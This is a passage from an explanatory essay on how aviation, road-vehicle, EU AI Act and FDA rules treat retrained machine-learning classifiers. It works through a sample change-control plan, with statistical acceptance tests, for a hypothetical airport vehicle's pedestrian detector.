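SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a matching industry standard, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. According to a presentation of the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only models that learn offline from labelled examples and don't adapt in service. Aviation engineers assign each function a design assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The draft covers nothing above C, the level for failures classed as "major". Engineers therefore couldn't use this standard to approve an aircraft classifier whose error alone could cause a fatal accident, even if the model were frozen.

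The draft also leaves little room for provisionally approving a model, because SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified, possibly with documented problems, or incorrect and not qualified. They had planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but the first ballot alone produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's page for the responsible working group, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

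EASA's proposal and the draft standard therefore exclude learning in flight, and the United States has no settled route to approving it. All three accept retraining between flights. An aircraft could probably also carry a second copy of the classifier that adapts during flight, as long as its outputs never reach the controls and it can't interfere with any system whose outputs do. Engineers could then compare the frozen and adapted models as described earlier.

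### Road vehicles

Many countries, including the EU members, Britain and Japan, approve road vehicles under regulations negotiated at the United Nations. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates. It applies to the manufacturer's procedures as well as to the vehicle. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update management system, which is valid for three years, and has to do the following for each update:

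1. Identify which vehicles and which software versions the update affects.
2. Assess whether it affects any system that has an approval, or adds or alters functions that didn't exist at the time of approval.
3. If it affects the approval, apply to the authority for an extension or a new approval before release.
4. Document the assessment, inform the vehicle's user and deliver the update securely.

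This combines approval of a procedure with approval of versions, because the authority certifies how the manufacturer decides what to submit and then examines the updates that affect an approval. Step 2 is the difficult one for a retrained classifier, because new weights may leave every described function in place and still make the vehicle worse at recognising kneeling people. The regulation doesn't set a tolerance for such changes, so a manufacturer has to justify its own.

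Regulation 156 also requires that a vehicle be able to restore the previous software version or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted. This rollback rule doesn't apply to a classifier that installs correctly and then misses more pedestrians. The regulation covers whether the right software arrived safely, and doesn't require measurements of the new model's error rate afterwards.

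The rules on automated driving come closer to that. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention. Manufacturers must have processes to monitor safety-relevant incidents that the system causes, close the gaps they find and update the vehicles. They must also report critical incidents to the authority. Monitoring incidents will reveal a bad update much later than counting classification errors, for the same reason that interventions are weak evidence about a classifier.

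A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026. UN regulations take effect no sooner than six months after the countries concerned receive formal notice, so this one couldn't bind manufacturers before 2027. The UN's guidelines for such systems rely on audits of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, tests, and in-service monitoring and reporting.

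Two voluntary documents deal more directly with learned components. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification rather than a full standard, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles from the choice of training data to measures during operation. UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case with performance indicators but sets no minimum performance. Under either document, engineers have to revisit the assurance argument when the classifier changes. A good monitoring record can support the revised argument, but it is not sufficient grounds under either document for installing the next model.

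In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no authority approves an update before release. The regulator corrects a bad update mainly through a recall, as in the 2021 Tesla case.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has rules for changes to systems it classifies as high-risk. These are systems for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment or critical infrastructure, and safety components of certain regulated products. Providers must put such a system through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before selling it or putting it into service.

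Article 3 defines a *substantial modification* as a change after that point which the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and which either affects compliance with the Act's main technical requirements or alters the intended purpose. In symbols, if $F$ stands for "foreseen", $C$ for "affects compliance" and $I$ for "alters the intended purpose", then

$$\text{substantial} = \lnot F \wedge (C \vee I)$$

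Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after every substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This amounts to approving a range of changes in advance, so the rule's strictness depends heavily on how broad that range may be. "The classifier will learn from new images" describes almost any future model, while "the error rate on images from these cameras will stay below 3.0%" excludes many models and can be checked.

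Under Article 15, providers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of *feedback loops*, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The monitor that learned to treat scenes as normal whenever the vehicle happened to pass safely would be an example, as would a classifier that retrains on its own answers.

Under Article 72, providers must also collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life to check whether it still complies. This monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and the risks. Article 72 doesn't prescribe an error measure, a sample size or a maximum detection delay, so a provider might comply with a monitor that is quite slow to detect changes. The European Commission's proposed package of amendments would have allowed even more flexibility by removing the requirement for a harmonised monitoring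 plan.

Most of this doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts products that come under certain older EU safety laws, including the type-approval rules for road vehicles and the aviation regulation. The Act instead amends those laws, through Articles 107 and 109 for vehicles and Article 108 for aviation (EASA, 2026). When the Commission writes new rules under the amended laws, it has to take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to that section.

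Section 2 contains Article 15 but not Articles 43 or 72. EASA's rules can therefore apply Article 15's requirement on feedback loops to aircraft, but Article 43's exemption for changes planned in advance doesn't automatically apply. A car maker can't use Article 43 to skip the checks in UN Regulation 156 when it releases a retrained classifier.

The high-risk rules will also apply later than planned. They were due to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for safety components of products. *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (McGinley, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products. The amending law, which entered into force in July 2026, also contains a carve-out for machinery. A vehicle that never leaves the airport may count as machinery rather than as a road vehicle, in which case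 its operator would have to look mainly to the machinery rules.

### Advance approval of medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed form of advance approval, which it calls a *predetermined change control plan*. A manufacturer submits the plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer may make the changes in the plan without a new submission. Congress gave such plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI has been final since December 2024. A plan has three parts:

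1. A description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining on images from additional scanners.
2. A modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will manage the data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and deliver the update. It includes the acceptance criteria.
3. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

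The changes must keep the device within its intended use. If a retrained model misses the acceptance criteria, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The protocol's update section covers how users learn of a change and, where appropriate, how the manufacturer will monitor the device in use.

Caption Guidance is an early example of a device with a predetermined change control plan. The software shows people who are not ultrasound specialists how to move the probe to take diagnostic images of the heart. For one of the studies behind the application, eight nurses learned to use it, and five cardiologists judged the quality of their images. The FDA authorised the software in February 2020, almost three years before Congress passed the law on such plans. In a 2021 action plan, the agency singled out the device for its use of a predetermined change control plan.

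The software suits this kind of approval better than many classifiers do. Its results are stored images, so specialists can review a new version's output without time pressure, and the person interpreting an image can often see that it is poor. If the guidance gets worse, the user can repeat the scan, whereas there is less time to correct a pedestrian detector's mistake.

### A change plan for the airport classifier

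No authority offers the airport operator such a plan, but writing one shows where the difficulties are. The description could allow retraining on newer images from the same cameras, with the same network design and the same five categories. It would exclude a new camera, a "dog" category and any change to the planner. Each of these changes would alter something that other parts of the vehicle rely on, so the evidence for those parts would no longer apply.

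The protocol could then require that:

- people who haven't seen the models' answers label a random sample, with one image per encounter
- the candidate's error rate is no more than 0.5 percentage points above the incumbent's and no more than 1 point above that of the best approved version, each with 95% confidence
- the candidate misclassifies fewer than 10% of crouching people, also with 95% confidence
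- engineers recalibrate the monitor before release
- one vehicle drives with the candidate for two weeks before the other nine receive it, with the old model, planner settings and thresholds ready to restore

Given enough labels, the hypothetical candidate with a 3.4% error rate would easily meet the two limits on overall error rate. But if it misclassifies 15% of crouching people, as in the earlier example, it should fail the third requirement. Without that requirement, the protocol would allow the operator to install it.

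Showing that a retrained classifier's error rate is below a fixed limit takes many test images. Suppose a good candidate misclassifies 5% of crouching people, and engineers test it on 200 images of them. To conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 10%, they can accept at most 12 errors, and the candidate has about an 80% chance of passing. With 100 images, they can accept at most four errors, and the same candidate would fail more often than it passed. Each vehicle encounters crouching people about twice a day, so ten vehicles need ten days to collect 200 new images.

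If engineers used the same set of 200 images every month, the results would gradually become too favourable, because the engineers would choose training methods that happened to do well on those images. An authority could prevent much of this by holding the images itself and returning only "pass" or "fail". Each answer would still reveal a little information about the images, so the set would still need replacing.

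### The case for certifying the procedure

The argument for advance approval is that waiting can do harm. Congress and the FDA have accepted this argument in medicine, and the EU legislature accepted a version of it in Article 43. If an authority takes 60 days to approve a winter candidate whose error rate is 0.6 percentage points lower, ten airport vehicles with a combined 2,000 encounters a day make about 720 avoidable errors in the meantime, and the winter may be over before the candidate is approved.

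Slow approval also gives a manufacturer that has to apply for each version a reason to save up its changes and release them together once a year. The outputs of the old and new models then differ more often, so comparing them requires more labels, and engineers find it harder to trace a new fault to one change.

Advance approval also fixes the acceptance criteria before the candidate exists. A manufacturer that writes its argument after seeing the results can emphasise the data slices where performance improved. The FAA concedes that regulators can't approve each version of a system that learns in service. They can either approve the learning process or keep such systems out of service.

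### The case against it

Aviation bodies have so far taken a different course from the FDA. SAE International and EUROCAE want a qualified model that does not change itself in service. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues in the Halldale article that AI systems must meet the same certification standards as any other aviation system, and that opaque ones are unsuitable for safety-critical use. None of these positions responds directly to the FDA's approach, and all are compatible with controlled retraining between flights. They do reflect a belief that someone should be able to vouch for the particular version that is flying.

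A procedure also protects people only from the harms that its tests can detect. Suppose the airport operator trains twelve candidates a year and one in ten is harmful. If the agreed tests stop 95% of the harmful ones, a harmful update gets through about once in 17 years. But if the harm is confined to a slice that the protocol omits, a harmful update gets through about once a year. An outside examiner who looks at each version might notice the omission, but once the authority has approved the procedure, the next outside review might not happen until something goes wrong.

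The EU and American rules leave the choice of reference model to the plan, so there is also a risk of bio-creep, the build-up of small losses over many accepted updates.

The objection about omitted slices seems to me the strongest, but it also applies to approving each version separately, since an examiner who receives only the overall error rate will miss the same harm. It supports narrow plans, periodic audits and an expiry date more than it supports a ban. Aviation's caution is easier to justify on the grounds that an aircraft classifier may act within a second, whereas a medical manufacturer can often ask an expert to check the output before it affects anyone. The aircraft classifier's most serious errors are also far too rare for any monthly test to measure.

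### A monitor's verdict in place of a retest

None of the regimes above allows the absence of an alarm to replace testing the new model before release. The FDA comes closest to reducing the burden by waiving a second review by its own staff, but the manufacturer still has to run the agreed tests. Article 43 of the AI Act likewise exempts the provider from a new conformity assessment but leaves the technical requirements in place. UN Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to assess an update before it reaches the vehicle.

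Monitoring starts after approval, and mostly serves to show that a model needs correcting, restricting or withdrawing. EASA lists separate questions for authorities to ask applicants about how they verified the model and how they will detect and manage declining performance and data drift after deployment. It makes sense to verify first, because monitoring a model that is already in control can show that it is acceptable only after people have been exposed to its errors.

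In shadow running, the candidate can't hurt anyone while the evidence accumulates. A paired comparison with true labels is a test that uses live images instead of stored ones. An applicant could reasonably propose it as the performance evaluation in a change plan, with DISCERN's audit records as part of the file. The plan would still need staged tests to cover situations that only the candidate's own driving would create. The case for using a label-free monitor this way is much weaker, because its results depend on assumptions that somebody has to check with labels.

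The FAA's idea of recurrent certification would give monitoring a larger role. An approval might last three months, for example, and lapse unless fresh labelled results showed that the system still met its limits. Missing data would then end the approval instead of being taken as a sign that the system was working well. The FAA hasn't worked out such a scheme. It does insist that responsibility for an AI system stays with its designer and maintainer, so a company would still be responsible if software automatically approved a retrained classifier for use.
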